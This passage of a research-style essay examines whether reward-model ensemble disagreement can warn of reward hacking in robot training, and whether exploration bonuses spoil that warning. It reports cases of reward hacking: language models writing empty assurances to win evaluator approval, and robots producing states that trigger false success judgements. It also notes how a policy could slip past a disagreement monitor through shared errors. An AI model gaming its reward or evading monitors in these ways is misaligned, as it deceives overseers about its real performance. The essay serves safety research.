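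Shared errors become more serious when something searches for high scores. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the models' errors follow a normal distribution and have no constant bias, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $v$ is the error variance of the average. For $K=32$, this limit is about 1.5 with the three unrelated models and 2.5 with the three correlated ones, although the correlated models disagree far less. Training a robot is also a search for behaviour that scores highly, and a much longer one. The bound doesn't cover training in which the policy and its errors keep changing together, but there is little reason to expect shared errors to matter less there.

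### Evidence from language models

The most direct measurements of how ensemble disagreement relates to reward error come from text, not robots. In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. To know the right answers exactly, they replaced people with a model trained on the full set of human comparisons, and trained the ensembles on answers sampled from its predictions. They then checked whether ensemble members disagreed more on comparisons where the ensemble's error was larger.

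Disagreement was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. Choosing queries by disagreement also worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar, because they all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer.

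This is a reason not to apply the figure of 0.36 directly to PEBBLE or RUNE, whose small reward models start from entirely different random weights. The figure may be more relevant to newer robot systems that take their rewards from large pretrained models, because separately fine-tuned copies of one such model would have a lot in common.

Judges from different model families can share errors too. In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would make the four look more alike, so the true number may be higher. Averaging still helped in a separate test on school mathematics problems, where a system chose among 32 answers. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and reduced how much the judges overrated the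 chosen answers.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show what can happen when training continues against such an ensemble. They trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the probability an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. After much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

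Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators, three of them from other model families and frozen during training. The reward curve became smoother, but the same collapse followed. The model had learned styles of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong, which is consistent with a shared error. They didn't report how much the evaluators disagreed, so disagreement may have risen before the collapse and could have served as a warning.

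Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked much better than adding more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the answers to 10% of the problems, and even 1% prevented most of the decline.

### Robots that exploited a learned reward

Robots also exploit mistaken rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge success from video. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in five runs. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to produce the situations that triggered these false reports.

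Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, all but a few of them simulated, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini-3-Pro, both since superseded. In most of the failures, the model estimated high progress on a task the robot hadn't done. With SOLE-R1, a model trained specifically to judge robot videos, the robots reached at least 50% on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

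A disagreement alarm might respond differently to these two kinds of failure. A flat, noisy reward doesn't steer the robot toward any particular behavior, and a person can see from the low scores that the robot isn't learning. A warning would be most valuable when an unfinished task gets high scores, because those scores look like progress.

Schroeder and colleagues traced the mistaken estimates to brief events that the models missed, partly visible objects, and scenes that looked nearly right, such as an object close to its target. Several models given the same video could easily make the same mistakes. When they trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, it gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited these errors more often. An ensemble trained on the same expert videos would probably share that weakness. Neither group used an ensemble of reward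 models, so their results show that robots can exploit reward errors, but not whether disagreement would reveal those errors.

### Disagreement between robot policies

Researchers have tested disagreement as a warning more thoroughly with policies than with reward models. The robots in these tests use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from human demonstrations and need no reward. Two of them disagree when they produce different actions for the same images and instruction, so this is neither dynamics disagreement nor reward disagreement.

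Many of these models generate actions by flow matching. They begin with random numbers and change them in small steps until they form a short sequence of movements. At each step, a network outputs a velocity, the direction and amount of the next change. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare the velocities of separately trained policies, a measure they call velocity-field disagreement. For two policies with velocities $v^1$ and $v^2$, it is approximately

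$$\frac1N\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl\lVert v^1_s(x_s)-v^2_s(x_s)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

averaged over several random starting points. Here $N$ is the number of steps, $x_s$ is the partly formed action and $s$ runs from 0 towards 1 as the action takes shape. A difference halfway through has a weight of 1 and a difference at $s=0.9$ has a weight of 9. With these weights, the sum approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

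When used to detect failures, velocity-field disagreement was 8 percentage points more accurate overall than existing methods. Römer and colleagues also used it to choose which demonstrations to request next, in a procedure called SAVE. On three real-world tasks, SAVE raised the average success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (October 2026), Keller, Bloße and colleagues repeated part of this work in simulation and examined what the disagreement was measuring. They compared it with a score that takes less compute, needs only one policy, and depends on how far a situation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's internal representation. After 75 requests for demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 54.7% of attempts when the requests were random, 61.9% when they were chosen by velocity-field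 disagreement, and 65.7% when they were chosen by one version of the single-policy score. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

Keller and colleagues also used both scores to decide when to hand a task to a stronger policy, which stood in for human help. On a scale from 0 (handing over at random) to 1 (the best possible choices in hindsight), velocity-field disagreement scored 0.48, and the two versions of the single-policy score reached 0.50 and 0.51. Counting the demonstrations available for each task scored 0.52. The disagreement had mostly identified which tasks the policy had seen little of. It scored only 0.07 when it had to pick out the harder starting positions within one task.

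The standard starting positions in this benchmark differ little, and much of the outcome depends on chance, so that last test was hard for any method. Keller and colleagues therefore changed the conditions, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera, and used a stronger policy trained to handle such changes. Velocity-field disagreement then scored 0.40 within tasks, and the better single-policy score reached 0.46.

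Unfamiliar conditions didn't always cause failures. Of the changes that this single-policy score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others reduced it to zero. An alarm based on unfamiliarity can't distinguish these cases, just as reward disagreement can't distinguish an untested reward from a split error.

These handovers also happened before the robot started moving. Keller and colleagues note that their experiments don't show whether the scores can warn of a failure in progress, or how often they would raise a false alarm over a whole run.

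### The missing test on robots

No published experiment seems to have tested reward disagreement directly as an alarm on a robot. The closest is probably *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), which reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble of value networks disagrees or when simulated human raters give different scores. In gridworlds and simulated walking and hopping tasks, this method reduced cases of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods.

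That result suggests that uncertainty can help prevent some reward failures, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty can serve as an alarm. The method changes training continuously and has no threshold, so it has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The value networks disagree about future return, and can disagree even when the reward is correct. Singha also assumes that the error in the reward is small wherever both kinds of uncertainty are small. A large shared error breaks this assumption, so the method's theory doesn't cover the failures that an alarm is most likely to miss.

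Much of what a direct test needs already exists in simulation, where experiments with PEBBLE and RUNE train three reward models and have a hand-written reward for comparison. Researchers could set the alarm threshold using runs in which the learned and hand-written rewards agree, then measure how often the alarm goes off in new runs of that kind and in runs where the two rewards diverge. They would have to report errors that split the ensemble separately from errors that all its members share, since an average could hide a complete failure to detect the shared ones. Some runs would also need a teacher that makes consistent mistakes, because a scripted teacher that is always right excludes one of the most likely causes of shared error.

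## Does the bonus destroy the warning? The argument premise by premise

Even if reward disagreement turns out to be higher in failing runs than in healthy ones, an exploration bonus could spoil the alarm, because it trains the robot to seek out the states that set the alarm off. The argument that the bonus destroys the warning has four steps:

1. High disagreement is a warning because healthy policies seldom show it.
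2. A bonus for disagreement makes healthy policies show it.
3. An alarm based on disagreement therefore no longer separates healthy runs from failing ones.
4. Disagreement has therefore lost its value as a warning.

No published paper seems to make the whole argument, but several researchers have taken positions close to one side or the other. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an alarm for a video-streaming program and took their measures of uncertainty from research on curiosity. They point out that their goal is very different, since a curious agent seeks uncertainty during training and theirs must avoid it in use. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) combines the two goals in one agent. The agent receives a reward for disagreement among dynamics models, but that reward is masked near states where a separate network predicts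 a catastrophe.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, expect one signal to serve as both bonus and warning. They want an agent's uncertainty to guide exploration during training, fall as the agent gains experience, and rise again if the agent later meets something unfamiliar. If uncertainty behaves this way, the bonus and the warning don't conflict because they are needed at different times.

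The choice between seeking and avoiding uncertainty can come down to a plus or minus sign, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They study language models, but the formula applies to robots too. If the possible rewards for an action follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, training can treat the action as worth

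$$\mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and a smaller $\beta$ gives uncertainty more weight. The plus sign comes from averaging over the possible rewards in a way that counts high ones more. The minus sign comes from imagining an adversary who lowers the reward but pays a price for departing from the models' predictions.

The push that sends a cup off the table has an average score of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.54. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the push is worth 0.78 with the plus sign and −0.38 with the minus sign. Holding the gripper above the handle is worth about 0.60 either way, so an optimistic robot pushes the cup and a pessimistic one doesn't. Hahami and colleagues recommend pessimism as the defence against reward hacking. An alarm needs neither sign because it uses only the disagreement. An engineer could watch the disagreement for signs of trouble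 while the robot trains with the plus sign, but according to the four-step argument, this can't work.

### Disagreement in healthy runs without a bonus

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on the idea behind the first step, that an agent is less uncertain in situations it met during training. A reward model is trained on situations people have judged, and a policy can move away from those situations even if it earns no bonus. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn that a policy trained on an imperfect learned reward may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

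Part of the reason is the optimizer's curse, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) discusses together with Goodhart's law. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated. The effect is strongest where the estimates are least accurate, which is often where reward models disagree.

Suppose a robot can lift a cup in ten familiar ways, each truly worth 0.50, and ten unfamiliar ways, each truly worth 0.30. Three reward models make unrelated errors, and the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 0.02 for the familiar lifts and 0.30 for the unfamiliar ones. The largest of ten normally distributed errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring familiar lift scores about 0.53 and the top-scoring unfamiliar lift about 0.76. The robot will usually choose an unfamiliar lift, where the spread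 among the models is typically about 0.4, compared with 0.03 for a familiar one.

Whether this run is healthy depends on whether people would accept the lift. If they would accept it as slightly clumsy, the run is healthy and has high disagreement without any bonus. If they would object to it, the run is the kind of failure the alarm is meant to catch. The optimizer's curse therefore shows that the baseline was never neutral, but not that healthy runs have as much disagreement as failing ones. A threshold set from healthy runs of the same system already allows for some drift. The alarm can work even if healthy runs often show a fair amount of disagreement, as long as they show less than failing runs.

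Drift is harder to account for when the policy is still changing. Afrin and Shihab's limit on how much a search can overrate its chosen response also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the models' errors stay calibrated given the search's history so far. This condition can fail during training.

Ensembles may also not reliably disagree more in unfamiliar situations. Charpentier and colleagues trained ensembles of 80 networks to predict future reward on three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They replaced the observations with random noise and checked whether uncertainty rose. The ensembles did poorly, while two methods with a mathematical guarantee of high uncertainty far from the training data did very well.

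Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) found the opposite in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the physics of some simulated tasks and corrupted the images in others, and ensembles detected the changes best of the three methods tested. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification* also reports that ensembles detected changed conditions reliably, and that they became more accurate as conditions moved further from those in training.

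None of these studies trained ensembles on human judgements, so they can't settle the question for reward models. They do suggest that before relying on a new ensemble, an engineer should check whether its disagreement differs between healthy and failing runs when no bonus is used. If it doesn't, the disagreement gives no warning that a bonus could destroy.

### How much the bonus raises disagreement, and for how long

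A bonus can affect the alarm only by changing the robot's behaviour. RUNE's bonus is small and fades, so it mainly decides between options with similar average scores. Even so, a few unusual steps can noticeably raise the reading of a monitor that averages disagreement over a run. If disagreement is normally 0.03 and the bonus moves 5% of steps into states where it is 0.54, the run's average rises to about 0.056, nearly double. The effect on the alarm therefore depends as much on the number of close choices as on the size of the bonus.

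The bonus may also shrink as the robot explores, as Sekar and colleagues' bonus for dynamics disagreement does, but for reward disagreement to shrink, someone has to judge what the robot found. In REC, only a third of the query pairs are chosen because the reward models disagree about them. Another third are random, and the rest pair a clip made since the last reward update with an earlier one. The teacher will probably see some of the behaviour that the bonus encourages, but most of the queries aren't chosen to show it.

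Another reason for caution is that an ensemble's disagreement may not fall just because training continues. Charpentier and colleagues expected uncertainty to fall as agents trained in a single environment, but it fell for only one of four methods, and for ensembles it rose or failed to settle. This may not apply to reward models, because a network that predicts future reward learns from targets that keep changing as the agent improves, while a person's answer to a query stays the same. The agents also explored by taking random actions, with no bonus for uncertainty.

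The effect of the bonus therefore depends on when the alarm is in use. During early training with RUNE, healthy runs may well show more disagreement than they would without the bonus. Long after the bonus has faded, any remaining effect comes from behavior the policy retains and from the clips of exploration that the teacher judged. Those clips may even have lowered disagreement. Liang and colleagues measured success rates and the accuracy of the learned reward, but a direct test would compare disagreement along the policy's path in runs with and without the bonus.

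### A shifted level and a narrowed gap

If the bonus does raise disagreement in healthy runs, whether the alarm still works depends on how disagreement changes in failing runs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of runs fail, and a run's average disagreement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 within both the healthy and the failing group.

Without a bonus, healthy runs average 0.10 and failing runs average 0.20. A threshold of 0.16 is two standard deviations above the healthy average, so 2.3% of healthy runs exceed it. The threshold is also 1.33 standard deviations below the failing average, so the alarm detects 91% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the alarm goes off for about 45 of them and for about 22 of the 950 healthy runs, so 68% of alarms are for failing runs.

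Suppose that with a bonus, healthy runs average 0.17 and failing runs average 0.22. The table shows what happens if the engineer keeps the old threshold or moves it, and compares this with a bonus that raises both averages by 0.07.

| Condition | Healthy average | Failing average | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No bonus | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.3% | 91% | 68% |
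| Bonus, old threshold | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 63% | 98% | 8% |
| Bonus, new threshold | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 37% | 46% |
| Bonus with equal rise, new threshold | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 91% | 68% |

With the old threshold, the alarm is almost useless because it goes off for about 600 healthy runs in every 1,000. Moving the threshold to 0.23 fixes the false alarms, but the alarm then misses nearly two thirds of failures. If disagreement had risen equally in both groups, moving the threshold would have restored the alarm completely.

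An engineer can therefore correct for a higher level of disagreement by recalibrating the threshold on new healthy runs, but no threshold can recover the information lost when the gap between healthy and failing runs narrows. The third step of the argument follows only if the bonus raises disagreement more in healthy runs than in failing ones.

The AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, measures the separation without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has more disagreement than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, it is 0.99 without a bonus, 0.88 when the gap narrows to 0.05, and 0.99 when both groups rise by the same amount.

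The gap could plausibly narrow. A robot in a failing run may have found a badly overrated state whose average score is so high that a small bonus doesn't change what it does. In a healthy run, many options may have similar scores, so the same bonus leads the robot to more uncertain states. Limits on the scores could add to this effect, because the spread can't rise much in failing runs where it is already near its maximum.

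The gap could also stay the same or widen. If the bonus adds similar detours to every run, both averages rise by similar amounts. If it draws failing runs further into states where the models disagree, disagreement may rise more in those runs than in healthy ones. The result probably depends on the task and the size of the bonus, and there is little reason to assume it would be the same for RUNE and REC.

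The gap also has to be large compared with the variation between runs. A bonus could leave the gap at 0.10 but make healthy runs vary more, because some find many uncertain states and others find few. If healthy runs average 0.17 and their standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.05, the threshold has to be 0.27 to keep the false-alarm rate at 2.3%. If failing runs average 0.27 and vary no more than before, the detection rate falls from 91% to 50%.

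The bonus might also change how often runs fail. If it leads to better preference queries and only 2% of runs fail instead of 5%, an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates is right 45% of the time instead of 68%. The alarm still separates failed runs from successful ones equally well, but there are fewer failures to find. An engineer who looked only at the share of alarms that were real could wrongly conclude that the monitor had become worse, when the reward model had improved.

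### Evidence on alarm quality

No published study appears to compare how well reward disagreement detects failures with and without a disagreement bonus. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied something other than the bonus.

The streaming experiment by Rotman and colleagues shows how high disagreement under normal conditions can weaken an alarm. Their program, Pensieve, learns to choose the resolution of each few seconds of video. When an alarm goes off, a simpler rule takes over. They compared three alarms. The first measured disagreement among five agents' choices, the second measured disagreement among five value networks, which predict future reward for a single agent, and the third detected unfamiliar network conditions directly. They calibrated the alarms to give equal performance under familiar conditions, then tested them on 30 combinations in which the training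 and test conditions differed.

The alarm based on the agents' choices had the lowest mean, below that of choosing resolutions at random. Its median was slightly better than those of the other two alarms, so a few very bad results seem to have lowered the mean. Rotman and colleagues conjecture that the agents had learned different but equally good policies and so disagreed even under familiar conditions. To match the other alarms under those conditions, this alarm needed a more tolerant threshold, which made it miss unfamiliar conditions. The value networks were less likely to disagree because they all assessed the same agent.

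This resembles the invented case where the threshold had to move to 0.23 and the detection rate fell to 37%. It supports the idea that disagreement from an innocent cause can hide disagreement that matters. But the agents earned no bonus, and the innocent cause was how the ensemble was built. A disagreement bonus might have a weaker or different effect.

Charpentier and colleagues varied exploration more directly. Some of their agents used Thompson sampling, which picks one network at random and takes the action it scores highest. Disagreement influences behaviour without an explicit bonus, because different networks may favour different actions. Other agents chose actions by sampling from the randomness that the networks predicted in future reward. The researchers plotted how well uncertainty detected random noise under each strategy in a simulated moon landing and two other tasks. Their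 discussion compares only the rewards, which were better with Thompson sampling. The agents also used the same strategy in testing as in training, so a difference in detection wouldn't isolate the effect of exploration during training.

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) studies disagreement among estimates of future reward as a warning signal on levels the agent hasn't trained on and, in other experiments, as an exploration bonus during training. Agents trained with the bonus did better on evaluation levels after the researchers turned the bonus off. This suggests that exploration can improve the final policy, but the researchers compared returns, so the result doesn't show whether the bonus made disagreement better or worse at detecting trouble.

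*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look for reward hacking, shows how researchers could report the missing comparison. Its three best detectors have an AUROC of about 0.96. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, has an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flags 35.3% of innocent cases at the standard threshold. The benchmark also gives the average AUROC for each data source, because pooling sources can raise a detector's score by comparing easy positive cases from one source with easy negative cases from another.

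A test of the bonus would need the same precaution. Researchers would have to calculate the AUROC separately for runs with and without the bonus, then compare the two figures. In the invented example, comparing healthy runs trained without a bonus to failing runs trained with one gives an AUROC of 0.998, but most of that apparent success would come from detecting the bonus. The AUROC is 0.99 when all the runs are trained without a bonus and 0.88 when all are trained with one.

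### What disagreement can still reveal

A weaker alarm can still be useful. In the case where the bonus narrows the gap and the threshold moves to 0.23, a run that sets off the alarm has a 46% chance of failing, compared with 5% for a run picked at random. The alarm misses most failures, so unflagged runs can't be assumed safe, but it would still make sense for engineers to check the flagged runs first.

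The bonus mainly changes which states the robot visits. How much the reward models disagree about a particular state depends on how they were built and trained. A run's average disagreement may therefore be high just because the bonus sent the robot to states the models disagree about, but the disagreement about any one state still shows how uncertain its score is. The bonus also affects the models indirectly, because the states the robot visits influence which clips people judge, and the models learn from those judgments.

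Disagreement that persists after labelling is especially useful because it may be a sign of a problem worth investigating. Suppose people judge 20 clips of the cup push, but the retrained models' scores for it still have a spread of 0.50. The bonus may explain why the robot pushed the cup so often, but it doesn't explain why the scores still differ after the judgements. People may be contradicting each other, or the models may lack an input that they need. The judgements may also cover whole clips without identifying which moment was bad.

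A rise in disagreement after the bonus ends is also hard to attribute to the bonus. In the example, disagreement in a healthy run should gradually fall from about 0.17 towards 0.10 as the policy trains on average scores alone. If disagreement rises to 0.20 instead, high average scores may be leading the robot into a region nobody has judged. The fall may take a while, because the policy can continue to behave as it did under the bonus. Even if disagreement rises, the learned reward may still be right about the new region.

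Low disagreement may even become more informative under a bonus. A robot with no reason to look for uncertain states may have missed them. If a robot has been trained well enough to find disagreement and still encounters very little, the states it can easily reach probably contain little. This is useful evidence about errors on which the models disagree, but errors that all the models share would remain hidden.

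### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is much harder to answer when the bonus continues after the query budget runs out. With RUNE's smaller budgets, queries end partway through training, after which the reward models' disagreement about each state is fixed. A policy that gets better at earning the bonus will then visit states with more disagreement over time, even if the learned reward is perfectly good. An engineer watching the average disagreement would see it rise, as it might if the robot were moving into states that the reward models overrate.

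Recalibrating the threshold is difficult too, because a limit based on healthy runs at 10 million steps may be too low at 20 million. The engineer also can't check whether disagreement falls after labelling, since there are no new labels. RUNE's schedule eventually reduces the bonus to almost nothing, after which a rise in disagreement would be a stronger warning. REC's bonus never ends, so the engineer can't wait for it to fade.

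Holding the spread at a target, as REC does, causes a different problem. Suppose more answers would otherwise have reduced the average spread on the judged clips from 0.09 to 0.02. REC's target of 0.05 works against this fall, so a spread that stays near 0.05 no longer suggests that the answers conflict or that the models lack information.

But Merk and colleagues added the target to keep the ensemble from collapsing, and an alarm based on a collapsed ensemble would never go off. Removing the target might therefore replace one faulty alarm with another. The target also applies only to an average over judged clips, so a spread of 0.54 in an unjudged state would still stand out against 0.05. However, an engineer couldn't tell from that number alone whether the robot went there because of the bonus or a high average score. REC combines the target with a permanent bonus and resets that can raise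 disagreement by themselves, so it is the clearest example of a method whose disagreement would be hard to use as a warning.

### The comparison with Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reward disagreement seems to fit, since the bonus turns a measure of uncertainty into a target.

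*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly related to the goal, so selecting for a high measure partly selects for error. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes beyond the range where the relationship held. Causal Goodhart involves changing a measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation.

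The causal form is probably the best match for the warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both long and good because they are informative, where making an answer longer doesn't make it better. Similarly, disagreement and reward failure can occur together because both are more likely in unjudged regions. A bonus can send a healthy robot into such a region and raise disagreement without causing a failure. Disagreement then has another cause, so it is weaker evidence of the cause the engineer is worried about.

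Goodhart's law applies most directly to the bonus's purpose of producing useful clips. The *Robustness* paper recounts how the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which could then breed and provide more tails. Similarly, a robot that keeps returning to an uncertain state after the last query earns a reward for disagreement that no longer contributes to learning.

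The analogy is weaker for the alarm, because the usual danger is that someone will keep the measure looking good while things go wrong. A policy trained to keep disagreement low could do this by finding errors that all the reward models share. The alarm would not go off, and the engineer might see nothing unusual. A disagreement bonus instead rewards the policy for setting off the alarm, so the immediate result is too many false alarms, which are easy to notice. An engineer who expects alarms in 2.3% of healthy runs and gets them in 63% will at least know that the threshold needs attention.

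Whether the robot gets a bonus or a penalty for disagreement could also affect which errors the policy finds. Suppose two bad states both have an average score of 0.70, but the models' spread is 0.04 in one and 0.54 in the other. A bonus of 0.8 times the spread gives scores of about 0.73 and 1.13, so the robot favors the state where the models disagree. A penalty of the same size gives about 0.67 and 0.27, so the robot favors the state where an alarm based on disagreement would miss the error. The penalty may still be safer overall, since it keeps the robot out of many uncertain states, but the remaining failures are harder to detect.

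The strength of the incentive also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi study how the damage from optimising a measure depends on the distribution of its errors, especially on how common very large errors are. As the word "benign" in their title suggests, a measure doesn't always become useless once it is a target. In the same two bad states, RUNE's starting weight of 0.05 would change the values only to 0.702 and 0.727, and the difference shrinks as the weight fades.

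## Ways to explore and still have a usable warning

The bonus can spoil the warning only if the robot earns it in the same runs that the alarm covers, and the bonus and alarm use the same disagreement. Engineers have at least eight ways to avoid this overlap or make it less harmful. No published experiment seems to have tested any of them as a safeguard for a reward alarm, so the evidence comes from research with other goals, mostly faster learning or fewer accidents.

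### End the bonus before monitoring begins

The simplest design is to turn on the alarm only after the bonus has ended, when it no longer encourages disagreement in healthy runs. RUNE's bonus already fades, and UBP2's planner hands over control when the query budget runs out. If REC's bonus ended at the drone's last query, about 26 million of the 30 million training steps would remain for training and monitoring without a bonus.

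The robot's behavior doesn't change immediately when the bonus ends, because its policy learns from estimates of future reward that still include the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 at every step adds 2 to the estimated return, and this excess disappears only as the estimates are retrained.

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) separates exploration from the task more completely. One policy explores with a bonus, and the algorithm then trains a second policy for the task on the stored data, without the bonus. It can also rebalance the data before training the second policy, which helps most on tasks that are hard to explore. An engineer would still need new healthy runs of the retrained policy to set the alarm threshold, because it may behave quite differently from the policy that collected the data.

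The main cost is that the robot has no alarm while it explores, which may be when it is most likely to break something.

### Let a separate policy explore

An engineer who wants an alarm throughout training can use two policies and monitor only the one trained without the exploration bonus. Plan2Explore separates its policies this way. ORAC, introduced in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate exploration policy for tasks in which a rare accident could be very serious.

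McCarthy and colleagues include a test in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2 if a guard is absent and 20 if one is present, while the long route always has a cost of 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route's average cost is 4.7, just under the limit of 5, but it exceeds the limit whenever the guard appears, so a cautious agent should take the long route. An earlier cautious method, WCSAC, often took neither route, which they attribute to too little exploration.

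ORAC starts from the task policy's usual action and shifts it slightly in the direction that most increases

$$\hat Q_R(s,a)-\bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q_R$ is an optimistic estimate of future reward, the average of two value networks plus a multiple of their disagreement. $\hat Q_C$ is an optimistically low estimate of the worst-case cost, and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. The robot acts on a shifted version of the task policy, but the task policy itself trains without any bonus. The maximum shift falls steadily to zero during training, so the two policies end up the same.

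When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC found it in six. When the chance was 10%, ORAC found it in eight runs and WCSAC in three. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC with similar worst-case costs. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during exploration, and they did not test an alarm.

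*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead multiplies the probabilities that the two policies give each action. Suppose the task policy gives lifting a cup a probability of 0.9 and pushing it 0.1, while the exploration policy gives 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.27 and 0.07, so after rescaling the robot pushes the cup about 21% of the time, compared with 10% under the task policy alone. The bonus doesn't bias what the task policy learns.

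To get a usable warning, the robot has to carry out some runs with the task policy alone. Checking what the task policy would do in states that the exploration policy reached isn't enough, because even a careful action may then start from an unusual state, such as one where the exploration policy has moved the cup to the edge of the table. If the runs are equally long, one task run for every ten exploration runs would take about 9% of the robot's time.

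The two policies still learn from the same data and reward models, so exploration may uncover an overrated state that the task policy then learns to exploit. An alarm in that case would be useful, because only the high average score would lead the task policy there.

### Calibrate on runs without the bonus

If the robot has only one policy, an engineer who wants to see what normal disagreement looks like has to copy the policy, train the copy on average scores alone for a while, and then run it. Switching off the bonus for a few runs won't change the robot's behavior, because a trained policy chooses actions from states and the reward affects it only through further training.

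The conformal ranking rule can set a threshold from healthy runs of the copy, but that threshold is valid only for more runs of the same copy. Applying it to runs with the bonus could produce many false alarms, like the 63% rate in the earlier example. Calibrating on runs with the bonus would correct the false-alarm rate, but if the bonus had narrowed the gap between healthy and failing runs, calibration could not restore it.

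The overhead depends on how many runs people have to check. A 10% false-alarm rate requires at least nine healthy runs. If each run takes 1,000 steps and the engineer recalibrates every 100,000 steps, nine runs add 9% to the robot's running time, while 99 would almost double it.

Nine runs may be too few, because the 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The threshold is the highest of the nine values, so if all nine fall among the lowest 80% of healthy values, the alarm goes off in more than 20% of healthy runs. The chance of this is $0.8^9\approx13\%$. With 99 runs and the 90th-lowest value as the threshold, the chance of a false-alarm rate above 20% is below 1%.

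Recalibration also has to continue for as long as the reward models keep learning.

### Keep a second ensemble out of the bonus

The engineer could also train two ensembles of reward models, using one for the bonus and reserving the other for the alarm. This removes a bias that comes from measuring disagreement with only a few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, the error for three models is 100%.

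Suppose a robot can reach ten states, and the true variance of the reward models' scores is 0.04 in each. If the scores are normally distributed and the engineer estimates each state's variance separately from three models, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.117. A robot that earns a bonus for variance will head for that state, although it is no more uncertain than the others. Three models from an unrelated second ensemble would give an average estimate of 0.04 there.

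A second ensemble doesn't help when the bonus leads the robot to a state whose reward really is more uncertain. If no one has judged a clip of the gripper upside down under the table, the members of each ensemble will probably disagree about it. The bonus therefore still raises the second ensemble's disagreement in healthy runs, though by less than the first's.

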